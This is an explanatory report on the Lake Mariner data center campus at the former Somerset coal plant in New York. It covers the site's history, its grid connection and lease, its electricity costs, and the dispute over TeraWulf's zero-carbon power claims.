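# The Lake Mariner data center campus in Barker, New York, and its power supply

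## From the Somerset coal plant to a data center campus

Lake Mariner is a data center campus on the shore of Lake Ontario, in the northwest corner of New York State, about an hour's drive from Buffalo. Its address is in Barker, the nearest village, but the site is in the Town of Somerset, in Niagara County. The state's last coal-fired power plant ran there until March 2020. TeraWulf, which began as a bitcoin miner, now runs the campus and owns its data centers. It leases the land from a company that belongs to its chief executive, Paul Prager. TeraWulf opened the site in 2022 to mine bitcoin, using specialized machines that compete to solve mathematical puzzles for new coins. Since then it has been putting up buildings for AI computing and leasing them to Core42, part of the Emirati technology group G42, and to Fluidstack, which supplies computing to AI developers. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack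 Lake Mariner* (2026), an outside estimate from July 2026, lists the users as G42 and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

Most figures quoted for the site are in megawatts (MW), but they measure different things. A megawatt is a rate of using or producing electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that flows at that rate in one hour, so a one-megawatt load that never switches off uses 8,760 MWh in a year. A power plant's rating measures the electricity it sends out. A data center's gross capacity is all the power that the site or building can draw, including cooling and electrical losses. Critical IT capacity is only the part that reaches the tenant's computers, so it is always smaller. The AI leases at Lake Mariner count critical IT megawatts: 60 for Core42 and about 380 for Fluidstack, according to TeraWulf's results for 2025. To serve both tenants in full, the campus must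 draw more than 440 MW.

### The coal plant

New York State Electric & Gas (NYSEG), the regional utility, built the plant, also known as the Kintigh Generating Station, in the early 1980s. Press accounts usually say it opened in 1983, but the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's grid and wholesale electricity market, lists it as in service from August 1984 in its *2019 Load & Capacity Data Report*. NYSEG sold the plant in May 1999 to AES Eastern Energy, which went bankrupt in December 2011 because it could not pay its bondholders. The creditors then formed a company, Upstate New York Power Producers, and took over the plant.

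Sources differ on who bought the plant next. According to OK Energy Today's *Last coal power plant in New York closed this week*, a summary of a Buffalo News report, Prager's company, Beowulf Energy, bought it in 2016 through a new firm called Somerset Operating Company. Power Magazine's *Last New York Coal Plant Set to Close* names Riesling Power as the buyer. Investigative Post's *Questionable data center assumptions* (2019) lists the owner as Heorot Power, which belonged to the private equity group Blackstone, and describes Beowulf as a separate company operating the plant. These companies may be layers of one structure, since Michael Enright was managing director of both Beowulf and Heorot. Beowulf also ran the Cayuga coal plant in the Finger Lakes town of Lansing.

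Sources also differ on the size of the plant, mostly because they use different ratings. NYISO listed a nameplate rating of 655.1 MW, but warned that nameplate figures are typically historical and may be out of date. The plant's dependable maximum output, after subtracting its own use, was 685.9 MW in summer and 692.5 MW in winter, and NYISO judged that the grid could deliver 686.5 MW of it. The federal figure of 686 MW, in EIA's *Coal-fired electricity generation in New England and New York has diminished* (2020), is evidently one of these rather than the nameplate. Most newspapers printed the owner's figure of 675 MW. Khan (2019), in *Notice of Intent to Retire*, called this the nameplate capacity, which does not match NYISO's entry. TeraWulf's *Our sites* rounds the plant's capacity up to 700 MW. None of these ratings measures how much power a data center on the site may draw.

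By the end the plant hardly ran. In 2018 it generated 593,000 MWh, about a tenth of what it would have made at its nameplate rating all year round. It produced nothing at all in May or June 2019, and its manager, Brian Gregson, said it had not run for a full month without interruption in at least five years. (For comparison, Epoch AI put the computers on the campus at 100 MW of IT power in July 2026. Running around the clock they would use 876,000 MWh a year, nearly half as much again as the coal plant produced in 2018.)

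Cheap natural gas had displaced most of those running hours. EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, found that New York's coal plants ran at 6% of capacity over the first eleven months of 2019. They ran mostly in winter, when home heating diverts gas from power plants and pushes up its price. Coal's share of the state's electricity had dropped from 15% in 2007 to under 1%.

In May 2019, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation finalized a limit on carbon dioxide from power plants, formally the Carbon Dioxide Performance Standards for Major Electric Generating Facilities (NYISO, *Reliability Needs Assessment*, 2020). The Buffalo News reported that the new regulations effectively made it illegal to burn coal for electricity, while Bloomberg Law's *New York’s Last Coal-Fired Power Plant to Retire Tuesday* (2020) said only that the plant would have needed costly upgrades.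 In the owner's retirement notice of November 2019, Nazar Khan, then a senior vice president of Somerset Operating Company, cited "sustained uneconomic conditions and regulatory uncertainty." That seems a fair description, since one owner had gone bankrupt more than seven years before the rule existed. The rule seems to have determined when the plant closed rather than caused the business to fail.

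Before a power plant in New York can retire, NYISO must check whether the grid can manage without it. NYISO's *Generator Deactivation Assessment* (2020) covered the five years from December 2020, using the demand forecast published in 2019. It found that generation shortages would not force the grid to cut off customers more often than the limit of one day in ten years, and NYISO cleared the Somerset plant to retire from March 12, 2020. The plant burned the last of its coal on March 13, stopped two minutes after midnight, and officially retired on March 31.

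The plant shut down in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic. Wozniak, in *Somerset power plant shuts down, idling 52 workers*, reported that the owner had furloughed 30 hourly employees the week before. How far employment had fallen by then is uncertain. The New York Times' *New York's Last Coal-Fired Power Plant Is Closing* (2020) gives a peak of several hundred workers two decades earlier, whereas Power Magazine's figure is about 100. Some of the last employees were ready to retire, but about twenty were not. The state expected its new climate law to create union jobs, but mostly in retrofitting buildings and with more of them downstate.

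Most of the tax revenue was gone before the plant closed. Investigative Post found that property taxes from the Somerset and Cayuga plants fell from a combined $21.5 million to $3.6 million over the ten years to 2019. Somerset's own loss was smaller than that total, but it hurt the Barker school district badly. The plant's payments in lieu of taxes had given the district surpluses for years, and by March 2020 only the savings from that period kept its budget out of deficit. Residents feared a merger with a neighboring district, but the superintendent dismissed the idea.

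### The Empire State Data Hub

In 2019, well before the coal ran out, the owner proposed turning Somerset and Cayuga into data centers under the joint name Empire State Data Hub. Power Magazine reported that the Somerset half would cost $550 million and be built on an 1,800-acre site, with a lakefront park for the town alongside. Both places had a cool climate and, more importantly, existing transmission lines. Jerry Goodenough, a local operations executive for the two plants, told residents at a presentation in Lansing that "data center guys chase energy."

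The developers wanted that energy at a low price, so they asked the New York Power Authority (NYPA), the state-owned body that runs the Niagara hydroelectric plant, for 100 MW of hydropower for Somerset and 25 MW for Lansing. As of October 2019 they had 10 MW for Somerset and 2 MW for Lansing. Lansing's share came through a program that blends hydropower with market power, so only half of it was certain to be hydropower. The award was small partly because NYPA compares the jobs a project creates with the megawatts it takes, and it rated Somerset poorly. The two sites together were to employ 160 full-time workers at $40,000 to $60,000 a year. By March 2020 the owner expected 30 to 40 jobs at Somerset, less than one for every two of the 100 megawatts it had sought.

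Goodenough acknowledged that without more hydropower, the data centers would run on ordinary grid power. The developers also discussed installing up to 90 MW of solar panels on the two sites, but as a separate project, and the state had already rejected their bids for solar funding in 2017 and 2018. This does not fit well with how supporters described the scheme. Utility Dive, reporting on the plant's closure in November 2019, wrote that renewable energy and batteries built on both sites would power the data centers.

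The data hub still had broad support. The Sierra Club and the state's building trades unions campaigned for it together, and 46 environmental and community groups wrote to Governor Andrew Cuomo in its favor. They saw the hub as a way to prevent the owner from converting coal units to gas, as it had earlier planned. Their letter asked the state to make the owner give up its air permits and to bar it from burning fuel at the sites again. There was no sign in 2019 that the owner would agree.

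Skeptics questioned the power supply and the prospect of subsidies. Gary Cook of Greenpeace pointed out that the region had only a limited allotment of hydropower and asked where the rest of the electricity would come from. E. J. McMahon of the Empire Center, a free-market think tank in Albany, did not object to a data center but opposed putting public money into it. Yahoo's data center in nearby Lockport had set a discouraging precedent, receiving $478 million in state and local subsidies, mostly tax abatements, and it would not pay its full property tax bill until 2035. Goodenough himself doubted that a lifelong welder would retrain easily for data center work.

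The hub's intended computing work later became the most contentious part of the proposal. A 2019 memo, which Goodenough reportedly sent to the county legislature, described "artificial intelligence programming" and large computational models, with the mapping of bird migration and reforestation as examples. It also said, "We are not targeting bitcoin or any other cyber currency." The memo included this assurance because bitcoin miners had been moving into upstate New York since 2018 for its cheap power, and towns had begun to ban them. The memo also included a threat that, if NYPA refused the 125 MW, the developers could go back to converting the Lansing plant to gas, supplied by as many as 60 truckloads a day, or sue the state over its coal rules.

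### Bitcoin first, AI later

Beowulf's executives launched TeraWulf in 2021. Prager became chief executive, and Khan, who had sent the retirement notice, became chief operating officer. Nearly all the other managers also came from Beowulf. Shortly before the Somerset Bitcoin mine opened, CryptoSlate's *What is driving Bitcoin miners to New York’s fading blue-collar towns?* described it as part of a $550 million project, the same figure the owner had given for the Somerset data center in 2019. Mining began in March 2022. In 2024, before the large AI leases, TeraWulf still had no building ready for AI work, only plans for a 2 MW trial followed by a 20 MW data center.

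The harshest reading of this sequence is that the 2019 promise was false when the developers made it. *Coal, Crypto, and False Branding*, Ahn's investigation for Hunterbrook Media, argues that they pitched the hub to the state "under the pretense" that it had nothing to do with bitcoin. Ahn's best evidence is a later interview in which Khan dated the idea that "we should be taking our power and mining bitcoin" to 2018 and 2019. Hardin, a Montana coal plant managed by Beowulf, also bears on the question. The memo cited it as a similar conversion from coal plant to data center. In October 2020 the bitcoin miner Marathon announced a contract to mine there, and Hardin's coal-fired output rose ninefold the next year.

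Hunterbrook's affiliated fund had bet that TeraWulf's share price would fall, so it stood to gain if readers believed the charge. Whatever Ahn's motives, the developers ruled out bitcoin in writing, and within three years many of the same people were mining it at Somerset. Their intent is harder to establish, because Khan's remark is vague about dates and does not mention Somerset, and a change of plan after 2019 would also fit the record. In the statements Ahn quotes, TeraWulf does not offer that explanation or any other. Its reply to Ahn answered a separate accusation by defending its use of zero-carbon power.

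The episode affected Lansing, where the town council believed that the data center would not mine cryptocurrency and felt "blindsided," according to an Ithaca Times report that Ahn cites. In 2022 the council proposed a zoning law to keep mining out, and TeraWulf's plans for the Cayuga site faltered. The company has since returned with a proposal for a data center called Lake Hawkeye, and the town has drafted a ban on all data centers in response. FingerLakes1.com reported in *TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests* (2026) that the company went to court in November 2026, alleging that Lansing had mishandled its public records requests and broken open meetings rules.

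## The grid connection and how the campus buys electricity

The plans for Somerset changed from a data hub to a bitcoin mine to an AI campus, but all depended on the same transmission lines. Two 345-kilovolt (kV) lines that once carried the coal plant's output away now bring power in, according to Data Center Richness' *Inside an Accelerated AI Data Center Project*, an account of a site visit. The plant connected to NYSEG's system at the Kintigh switchyard, as Khan noted when he announced its retirement. A switchyard is a set of switches and circuit breakers that can join lines or isolate one that has failed. A substation on the campus then lowers the voltage to a level the buildings can use.

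Equipment built to send out nearly 700 MW can take in a similar amount, because power lines and transformers carry alternating current equally well in either direction. Their main limit is heat, which depends on the size of the current. In a three-phase line, power is about 1.73 times the voltage times the current, so 700 MW at 345 kV means about 1,170 amperes in each phase, whether the power is leaving Barker or arriving.

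At full output, the coal plant supplied almost 700 MW to western New York. Replacing it with a campus that draws 500 MW is a change of nearly 1,200 MW at one point on the grid, and other plants and lines have to make that up, even when one of the two lines at Barker fails. The change also affects local voltage, which a power plant helps to hold up and a large load tends to pull down. NYISO's check before the coal plant retired did not establish whether the grid can handle these effects, because it used a demand forecast from 2019, before the campus existed.

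A large new load therefore needs its own study. Under NYISO's *Open Access Transmission Tariff*, the rules for using the state's transmission system, NYISO works with the utility that owns the lines to determine whether a proposed connection "may degrade system reliability". The procedure covers loads above 10 MW that connect at 115 kV or higher, according to a NYISO technical bulletin (2025). National Grid, another upstate utility, says it applies to increases as well as to new loads, so a campus approved for one amount must return to NYISO before drawing substantially more. National Grid also requires customers to contribute to the cost of the upgrades they need.

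### 500, 750 and 250 megawatts

TeraWulf's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for 2025, puts Lake Mariner's gross capacity at about 500 MW "in the near term" and its potential capacity at about 750 MW, subject to additional approvals from NYISO. The *Form 10-K* for 2024 made reaching 750 MW conditional on "certain transmission upgrades". The two conditions are compatible, since a study of the larger load would show which upgrades it needs, but the later wording makes it clearer that TeraWulf cannot reach 750 MW through construction alone.

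The same number appears in the ground lease with a different meaning. According to *Leases*, a note to TeraWulf's accounts for 2025, the landlord grants access to power and infrastructure equipment for up to 750 MW. This is a right to use equipment on the site, and a landlord cannot approve a larger draw from the grid. TeraWulf is less careful about the difference on its website, where *Pioneering Sustainable Bitcoin Mining* lists "750 MW of infrastructure capacity" among the basic facts about the campus.

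The remaining 250 MW still needed approval in the summer of 2026. In its second-quarter results of August 5, TeraWulf (2026) said it was pursuing this additional power "subject to applicable interconnection approval." Interconnection.fyi, a website that tracks requests to connect to the grid, listed two TeraWulf requests, Lake Mariner Data II and Wulf Compute Data Center II, as active in May. It is unclear whether both are part of the 250 MW and, if so, how it is divided between them. There was no public sign of a decision by early December.

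Many other large projects are in the queue with TeraWulf's. NYISO had six large load projects waiting in 2022, with a combined demand of 1,000 MW, and 48 at the end of 2025, according to Best Law Firms' *NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process*. NYISO planned to work on changes to its load interconnection rules during 2026. The changes could affect how long a project takes, what studies it needs and which upgrades its owner must pay for, but it is uncertain whether they would apply to requests already in the queue.

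Even without further growth, 500 MW may barely be enough. TeraWulf has leased out 438 MW of critical IT capacity at Lake Mariner, which leaves 62 MW for cooling and electrical losses. At its campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, it has leased out 401 MW of critical IT capacity against 480 MW gross, and in Lansing it expects 320 MW from 400 MW. At those ratios, Lake Mariner would need roughly 525 to 550 MW. Liquid cooling and the cool lakeshore air may lower that figure, and the computers are unlikely to all run at their maximum at once.

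500 MW is not enough for both the full AI load and the 245 MW of bitcoin mining capacity that the campus had at the end of 2025, so mining has to shrink as the tenants move in. *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reported that 102 MW of AI capacity was earning rent in the third quarter of 2026, and that TeraWulf expected to deliver the rest by the end of March 2027. If it keeps to that schedule, the campus will soon have little spare capacity until NYISO approves more.

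### How much time the old connection saves

The lines were the site's main attraction for AI computing. "For powered land, the grid connection is the long tent pole," Sean Farrell, TeraWulf's chief operating officer, told Data Center Richness, meaning that it takes longer than anything else. Barker also had plenty of already industrial land, and TeraWulf leases only about a tenth of the 1,800-acre power plant property. The cool climate helps by reducing the electricity needed for cooling, which leaves more for the computers. Fiber-optic cable is also essential, but it is much easier to extend to a remote site than a 345 kV line.

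TeraWulf says it does not use lake water for cooling, although the coal plant left behind an intake from Lake Ontario. Its cooling system recirculates the same liquid in a closed loop and takes a small amount of utility water each day.

Farrell's argument about speed is that an interconnection study takes one or two years, while connection delays in most major data center markets run from three to seven. The second figure covers the whole connection process, not just the study. NYPA (2024) estimated that connecting a large load to its own transmission system takes about 3.5 to 6.7 years, including two to four years for the longest phase, which is presumably construction. NYPA's timetable does not govern the Kintigh switchyard, but it suggests that a former coal plant may save time by avoiding much of the building work, though it still needs the study.

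TeraWulf has moved quickly where it already had power. It signed its first ground lease in May 2021 and was mining ten months later. Fluidstack signed its leases in August 2025, and the first of them took effect in July 2026. The bitcoin mine probably helped TeraWulf move quickly for Fluidstack, since the company has been converting parts of the mining infrastructure for AI use.

An existing switchyard evidently does not guarantee a quick decision. TeraWulf was already telling investors about an expansion to 750 MW in March 2025, but seventeen months later the extra 250 MW still lacked approval. Somerset Solar, a planned 125 MW solar farm that would connect at the same Kintigh switchyard, entered NYISO's queue in August 2020, and Infrasure's *Somerset Solar (NYISO-1079)* still lists it in the system impact study phase. Power plants and loads go through different procedures, though, and the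 solar farm's delay may have other causes.

### The ground lease

Prager runs TeraWulf and also controls its landlord, so he has an interest on both sides of the ground lease. The original lease had an eight-year term, which may have been enough for a bitcoin mine but was shorter than the ten-year terms the AI tenants later agreed to. In October 2024, two months before the Core42 deal, TeraWulf and the landlord replaced it with a 35-year lease on a larger area. The new lease renews automatically for up to nine five-year periods unless TeraWulf gives notice, so it could last 80 years.

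For this change, TeraWulf gave the landlord's parent company 20 million shares, worth $68.8 million, and $12.0 million in cash. It also pays rent that rises each year and a share of the landlord's costs of owning and running the premises. Since a reorganization in August 2025, the leases have covered 162.7 acres (Data Center Richness gives 180). The payment in shares and cash comes to about half a million dollars an acre, before any rent. This is a high price for land in a rural town, so most of the value must come from the access to power.

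An amendment of May 2025 also lets the landlord send a non-voting observer to TeraWulf's board meetings as long as the landlord and its affiliates own at least 15 million shares. Unless the TeraWulf companies that operate the campus are in serious default, no one can replace them without the landlord's consent, which the landlord cannot withhold unreasonably.

When the lease ends, the landlord gets all the buildings. The initial term runs until 2059, more than a decade after the current AI leases would expire even with every renewal. It is hard to judge from the accounts whether the terms were fair to TeraWulf's other shareholders, but Prager's position makes it reasonable to ask.

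### What the electricity costs

Under an agreement of February 12, 2022, the New York Power Authority (NYPA) supplies Lake Mariner with 90 MW of "high load factor" power, meaning power for customers whose use stays close to its peak most of the time. NYPA resells market power as well as generating its own, so the agreement does not necessarily mean the power is hydroelectric. TeraWulf buys the rest of the campus's electricity at hourly market prices in Zone A, the westernmost pricing zone of the New York grid.

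The price in each zone reflects the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. Western New York has a lot of cheap generation and a limited number of lines to carry the power east. When those lines are full, the surplus stays in the west and the price there falls below the price downstate. TeraWulf presented the campus's location at a "structurally congested point" as an advantage. Buyers there do benefit from the lower price, but a campus that draws 500 MW around the clock will use up some of the surplus that keeps it low.

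The 90 MW covered by the NYPA agreement is a shrinking share of the campus's capacity. It was 46% of the 195 MW of mining capacity Lake Mariner had at the end of 2024. It is 18% of 500 MW and would be 12% of 750 MW. The agreement lasts ten years from NYPA's first delivery. If deliveries began in 2022, it will end in 2032, about four years before the initial term of the first Fluidstack lease ends.

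It is also not entirely clear what the 90 MW is for. TeraWulf described it as supporting bitcoin mining in its report for 2024, but counted it toward the campus's total needs in its report for 2025. It is unclear whether NYPA has agreed to supply the AI tenants on the same terms.

TeraWulf's website gives a target of about 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour ($45 per megawatt-hour) "year-round", with all charges included. The report for 2024 used the same figure as a long-term estimate and put the historical market cost at about 4.0 cents.

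The actual cost in 2025 was well above that. According to TeraWulf's report for the year, its mining business used 1,344,760 MWh, an average load of about 154 MW. The power cost $80.2 million, or 6.0 cents per kilowatt-hour, after the company deducted $17.7 million of income from demand response (payments for cutting its use when the grid is strained). Without that deduction, it cost $97.9 million, or about 7.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even after the deduction, TeraWulf paid about a third more than the $60.5 million it would have paid at its advertised price of 4.5 cents, though one expensive year does not refute a long-term estimate.

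### Who can switch off, and who pays

A bitcoin mine is unusually well suited to demand response. It has no customers waiting for results and no unfinished work to lose, so an hour without power costs it only the bitcoin it would have earned in that hour. TeraWulf earned $82.0 million from mining in the first half of 2025. If it used about half of the year's electricity in those six months, each kilowatt-hour brought in about 12 cents. When the market price of electricity is higher than that, the machines lose money by running. A payment for switching off makes it worth stopping at a lower price.

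TeraWulf took part in three such programs in 2024. Under the Special Case Resource program, NYISO pays large users to be available to cut demand when supplies run short. The Demand Side Ancillary Services Program lets them sell short-notice reserves to the grid, much as a power plant does. The Commercial System Relief Program pays them to reduce demand when a utility expects its own network to be near its peak. These programs, along with the choice to avoid expensive hours, help explain why the average load in 2025 was only 154 MW while mining capacity rose from 195 to 245 MW. Some of the mining space probably also stood empty or held machines that did not work.

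AI tenants have far less reason to stop when electricity is expensive. Griffin reported $63 million of lease revenue for the third quarter of 2026 from 102 MW of critical IT capacity, which is about 28 cents per kilowatt-hour over the whole quarter. Part of that is probably reimbursement for electricity, but at 2025 power prices roughly 20 cents would be left as rent for the building. The tenant has also bought or rented the chips inside, which typically cost much more than the building, so leaving them idle to avoid an expensive hour of electricity would rarely be worthwhile.

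Contracts are another obstacle to demand response. TeraWulf warned investors in its *Form 8-K* (2025) that its agreements with AI customers typically contain service level commitments, and that it could owe substantial damages if it broke them. TeraWulf therefore cannot cut a tenant's supply in return for a demand-response payment unless the tenant's contract allows it. Such cuts can be technically feasible. A training run saves its progress at intervals and can resume later, though a service that answers users' requests cannot pause so easily. Standby generators could also replace grid power for a few hours, if their permits allowed it. For now, the demand-response income comes from mining, and it will probably shrink as mining does.

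Tenants probably pay for their own electricity. The accounts list power delivery among the services that come with the AI leases, and they separate fixed rent from variable payments, which came to $3.1 million in 2025. The first two Core42 leases began in July and August, and the campus had 18 MW of critical IT capacity at the end of the year. Running that much equipment from mid-August to December at 6.0 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $3.6 million, so the variable payments could be mostly reimbursement for power. If the later leases work the same way, the tenants bear most of the risk that electricity at Lake Mariner costs more than TeraWulf advertises. On a constant load of 500 MW, the difference between 4.5 and 6.0 cents per kilowatt-hour is about $66 million a year.

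## The claim of largely zero-carbon power

TeraWulf has promoted the electricity at Lake Mariner as clean and cheap. When mining began in March 2022, the company announced that the site used "more than 90% zero-carbon energy." Zero-carbon power includes hydropower, wind, solar and nuclear, but nuclear is not normally counted as renewable. Much of the later dispute was about the difference between zero-carbon and renewable power.

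In November 2022, New York restricted new air permits for bitcoin mines that take their power from fossil-fuel plants. TeraWulf told investors that the law would not affect Lake Mariner, and quoted a zero-carbon figure of more than 91%. The law did not apply to the site, regardless of that figure, because the site buys its power from the grid instead of directly from a fossil-fuel plant.

### Where the percentages come from

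The highest figure TeraWulf has published, 95%, covers all its mining in 2023. According to TeraWulf's *2023 Energy Mix & Consumption Data*, Lake Mariner used 705,400 MWh that year, and Nautilus, a mine next to a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, used 320,494 MWh. TeraWulf evidently counted Nautilus's power as entirely zero-carbon and Lake Mariner's as 93%, which gives a weighted average of 95.2%. Nautilus was the only site where TeraWulf bought power from an identifiable zero-carbon plant, and it sold its 25% stake there in October 2024.

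TeraWulf took the 93% figure for Lake Mariner, and the 91% and 89% that followed, from NYISO's data on Zones A to E, the five pricing zones that NYISO counts as upstate. The figures describe those zones as a whole, not what the campus buys, so they would apply to any other electricity customer there.

The figures are also older than TeraWulf's labels suggest. The 93% it used for 2023 described 2022. TeraWulf's *2024 CSR Report* gave 91% as the company's clean share for all of 2024, but the company was already quoting that number in August 2024. The 89% for 2025, in TeraWulf's *FY2025 Corporate Responsibility Report*, comes from NYISO's *Power Trends 2025* (2025), which was published during that year and so presumably describes 2024.

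NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026) gives the actual figure for 2025 as 87%. (The output it lists for each fuel gives 86.4%, so NYISO seems to have added up rounded shares.) TeraWulf could not have used this number in its report, which came out three months earlier. Most of the drop from 89% came from hydropower, whose share of upstate generation fell from 39% to 34%, while nuclear and wind gained slightly.

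TeraWulf's *WULF Mining* web page mistakenly attributes the 89% to Zone A alone, and Data Center Richness repeated the error in 2026. The figure covers all five zones, and every nuclear plant in the state is outside Zone A. Zone A has the Niagara hydroelectric plant, so its own mix may be just as clean, but the 89% figure is not evidence of that.

### Hunterbrook's investigation and TeraWulf's reply

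In August 2024, Ahn asked two state bodies about TeraWulf's claims. NYPA, whose 90 MW then covered nearly half of the site's capacity, replied that none of the power it supplied to TeraWulf "can be claimed as renewable power." Other NYPA programs sell hydropower to businesses, but NYPA buys the electricity for its high load factor program on the wholesale market, and it told Ahn that the program "does not have NYPA hydropower tied to it." In a company video, Patrick Fleury, TeraWulf's chief financial officer, called the arrangement "a long-term contract to buy wholesale power from Niagara Falls," a description that is hard to defend given NYPA's reply.

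NYPA's carbon accounts are consistent with its answer. For 2024, the New York Power Authority's *Statement of Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Emissions* lists 4.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent from electricity bought for resale, more than twice the 2.0 million tonnes from its own operations. The resale figure covers all of NYPA's resale customers, but it shows that NYPA counts emissions from market power even though it also owns dams.

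The other body was the New York State Energy Research and Development Authority (NYSERDA), which manages the state's renewable energy certificates (RECs). Each certificate records one megawatt-hour of renewable generation, and the plant's owner can sell it separately from the electricity. Nobody can trace power through a shared grid from a plant to a customer, so certificates establish who may claim the renewable generation and ensure that only one customer may claim each megawatt-hour. Without a certificate, NYSERDA told Ahn, "there is no legal claim to the renewable attributes of electricity."

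TeraWulf confirmed that it had bought no certificates and argued that they are not a true measure of whether a company is zero-carbon. In its formal statement, it said its commitment to zero-carbon resources "is supported by verifiable data." It also pointed out that 91% of the electricity generated in its part of the state came from zero-emission sources.

Hunterbrook's affiliated fund bet against TeraWulf and held shares in a competitor, Core Scientific. Those interests are a good reason to be wary of Ahn's word "greenwashing", but a much weaker reason to doubt the emails from NYPA and NYSERDA, which TeraWulf did not dispute in the replies Ahn quotes. The investigation is weaker where it treats "renewable" and "zero-carbon" as the same thing. Nuclear plants are the largest source of electricity in upstate New York, at 42% of generation in 2025, and a statement about renewable certificates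 does not settle how to count nuclear power in a zero-carbon claim.

TeraWulf then changed its wording. In May 2024 it had told investors that "clean" power fueled its mines, but its next quarterly report, published eight days after Ahn's article, called the power "predominantly clean." TeraWulf also removed the slogan "accelerating the transition to a zero-carbon future" from its homepage, according to Hunterbrook Media's follow-up, *TeraWulf Quietly Walks Back “Zero-Carbon” Branding*. The follow-up appeared in late 2024, when the fund was still betting against the stock. TeraWulf did not answer when Hunterbrook asked whether regulators or a new legal analysis had prompted the changes.

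TeraWulf retreated only partly. It described its infrastructure as "predominantly zero-carbon" in August 2025 (TeraWulf, 2025) and used the phrase "primarily powered by low-carbon energy" in its November results (TeraWulf, 2025). In 2026, it still listed "predominantly zero-carbon grid power" among Lake Mariner's attractions. "Predominantly" at least matches the company's own percentages, which never reached 100.

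There is no public sign that TeraWulf has bought certificates since. In its report for 2024, the company presented this as a virtue, saying that its data centers are in places where they can "directly source zero-carbon energy" instead of relying on certificates. But TeraWulf buys its power on the market, partly through NYPA, so it is not sourcing directly from any plant. The report for 2025 is more careful and says only that the company does not rely on "unbundled" certificates, which are sold separately from the electricity.

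### The case for the regional average

TeraWulf has a better defense than the one it gave Ahn. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard most companies use to report emissions, allows two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity. The location-based method multiplies a customer's electricity use by the average emission rate of the surrounding grid, regardless of the customer's contracts. The market-based method bases emissions on those contracts and on certificates. NYPA reports both figures for the electricity it uses itself, and takes its location-based rates from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

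Lake Mariner does very well on the location-based method. EPA's *Summary Data* (2025) lists a 2023 rate for upstate New York of 242 pounds (0.11 tonnes) of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. This is the lowest of the 27 regions EPA lists and less than a third of the national average of 767 pounds. EPA publishes these regional rates because the average differs a great deal from place to place, even though individual customers can hardly know where their electricity comes from, as the EPA guidance quoted by Ahn says.

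Even under the market-based method, a customer without certificates can count its power as the "residual mix" rather than as all fossil. The residual mix is what remains of the regional mix after subtracting the clean power that others have claimed. Center for Resource Solutions' *2024 Residual Mix Emissions Rates (2022 Data)* (2024) calculates it by removing sales certified under the organization's Green-e program. In upstate New York, plenty of nuclear power and hydropower should remain, although some of the hydropower already belongs to NYPA's other customers.

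Ahn also objected that NYISO's percentage describes what upstate plants produce, while TeraWulf presented it as what customers there consume. TeraWulf did get this wrong, but the error matters less than it sounds. If a region exports its surplus, the power it keeps has on average the same mix as the power it exports, so only imports would make the mix consumed differ from the mix produced.

The choice of region matters much more. The statewide zero-carbon share was 49% in the NYISO report that Ahn cited in 2024, and 46% in 2025. Downstate it was 4%. NYISO runs the state as one system, so counting only Zones A to E leaves out most of the gas plants that balance it. This is more misleading when the transmission lines between upstate and downstate have spare capacity, because the two regions then work as a single grid and the statewide share is the fairer description. When the lines are full,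 upstate is closer to being a separate grid.

Neither average shows the effect of adding a large customer. TeraWulf used 1,365 gigawatt-hours (GWh, or thousands of megawatt-hours) in 2025. A campus drawing 500 MW all year would use 4,380 GWh, about 3,000 GWh more. If upstate gas plants supplied all of the increase, the upstate zero-carbon share would fall from 86% to 83%. If downstate gas plants supplied it, the upstate share would not change, and TeraWulf could keep citing the same percentage while the state's emissions rose by more than a million tonnes a year.

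### What certificates would cost

TeraWulf could make a legally sound renewable claim by buying certificates. Ahn used NYSERDA's minimum price for 2023, $7.95 each. At that price, covering the 195 MW of mining capacity the site had in 2024 would cost:

195 MW × 8,760 hours × $7.95 = $13.6 million a year

This assumes that every machine runs all year. The cost would be about $10.9 million for the electricity TeraWulf actually used in 2025, and $34.8 million for a constant 500 MW. This would add 0.8 cents to each kilowatt-hour. That is a serious expense for a bitcoin miner, which earns the same for a coin however it powers its machines.

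Certificates from elsewhere in the country are cheaper. 3Degrees' *U.S. Renewable Energy Certificates*, a vendor's price page, lists them for 2026 at $2.15 to $4.47 each, which would lower the bill for 500 MW to between $9 million and $20 million. It is less clear whether they would satisfy New York's rules for a claim about power used in the state.

Buying enough certificates could also be difficult. In April 2026, NYSERDA (2026) sought offers of about 5.6 million certificates a year from newer renewable plants to meet the state's own goals. A constant 500 MW load would need 4.4 million a year. Buying that many might encourage developers to build more plants, but buying certificates from a wind farm that would have run anyway changes who gets the credit without reducing emissions.

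### Surplus power

TeraWulf has also claimed that its mining uses power nobody else needs. Fleury said this power "otherwise would effectively go to waste", and in its energy data for 2023 the company described its sites as absorbing surplus renewable energy. If this is true, the campus would add hardly any emissions, and the argument about averages and certificates would matter little.

NYPA rejected the idea, telling New York Focus in a reply Ahn cites that it finds buyers for its output among public bodies or on the open market. Marguerite Wells, head of the Alliance for Clean Energy New York, a trade group, told Ahn that any crypto facility adding load upstate "is automatically doing it with a gas plant."

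Her reasoning concerns marginal generation, the output of whichever plants run harder when demand rises. Nuclear, hydroelectric, wind and solar plants cost little to run once built, so they generally produce all they can already. Gas plants often have spare capacity, so they burn more gas when a data center switches on. NYISO's data support this, since gas plants frequently set the market price in New York, which means they meet the last bit of demand. The state's power plants also began emitting more carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour around the time the Indian Point nuclear plant closed, and losing a steady supply of clean power affects the remaining plants in much the same way as adding a steady load.

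Wells's "automatically" is too strong, because there is an exception when the transmission lines out of a region are full. NYISO may then have to tell wind farms there to produce less than they could, and a customer on the same side of the bottleneck can use power that would otherwise be wasted. This is the best version of TeraWulf's argument. Wood Mackenzie's *Reliability crossroads* (2026) describes such a bottleneck, with "constrained transmission" between an energy-rich upstate and a downstate that depends on fuel-burning plants.

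But full transmission lines do not prove a surplus. If gas plants are still running upstate, they will supply the extra power, and upstate plants able to burn gas produced about 8,300 GWh in 2025. The location of any surplus is also uncertain. In its latest long-term outlook, NYISO calls specifically for transmission upgrades in northern New York (The Post-Journal, 2026), whereas Barker is in the far west of the state.

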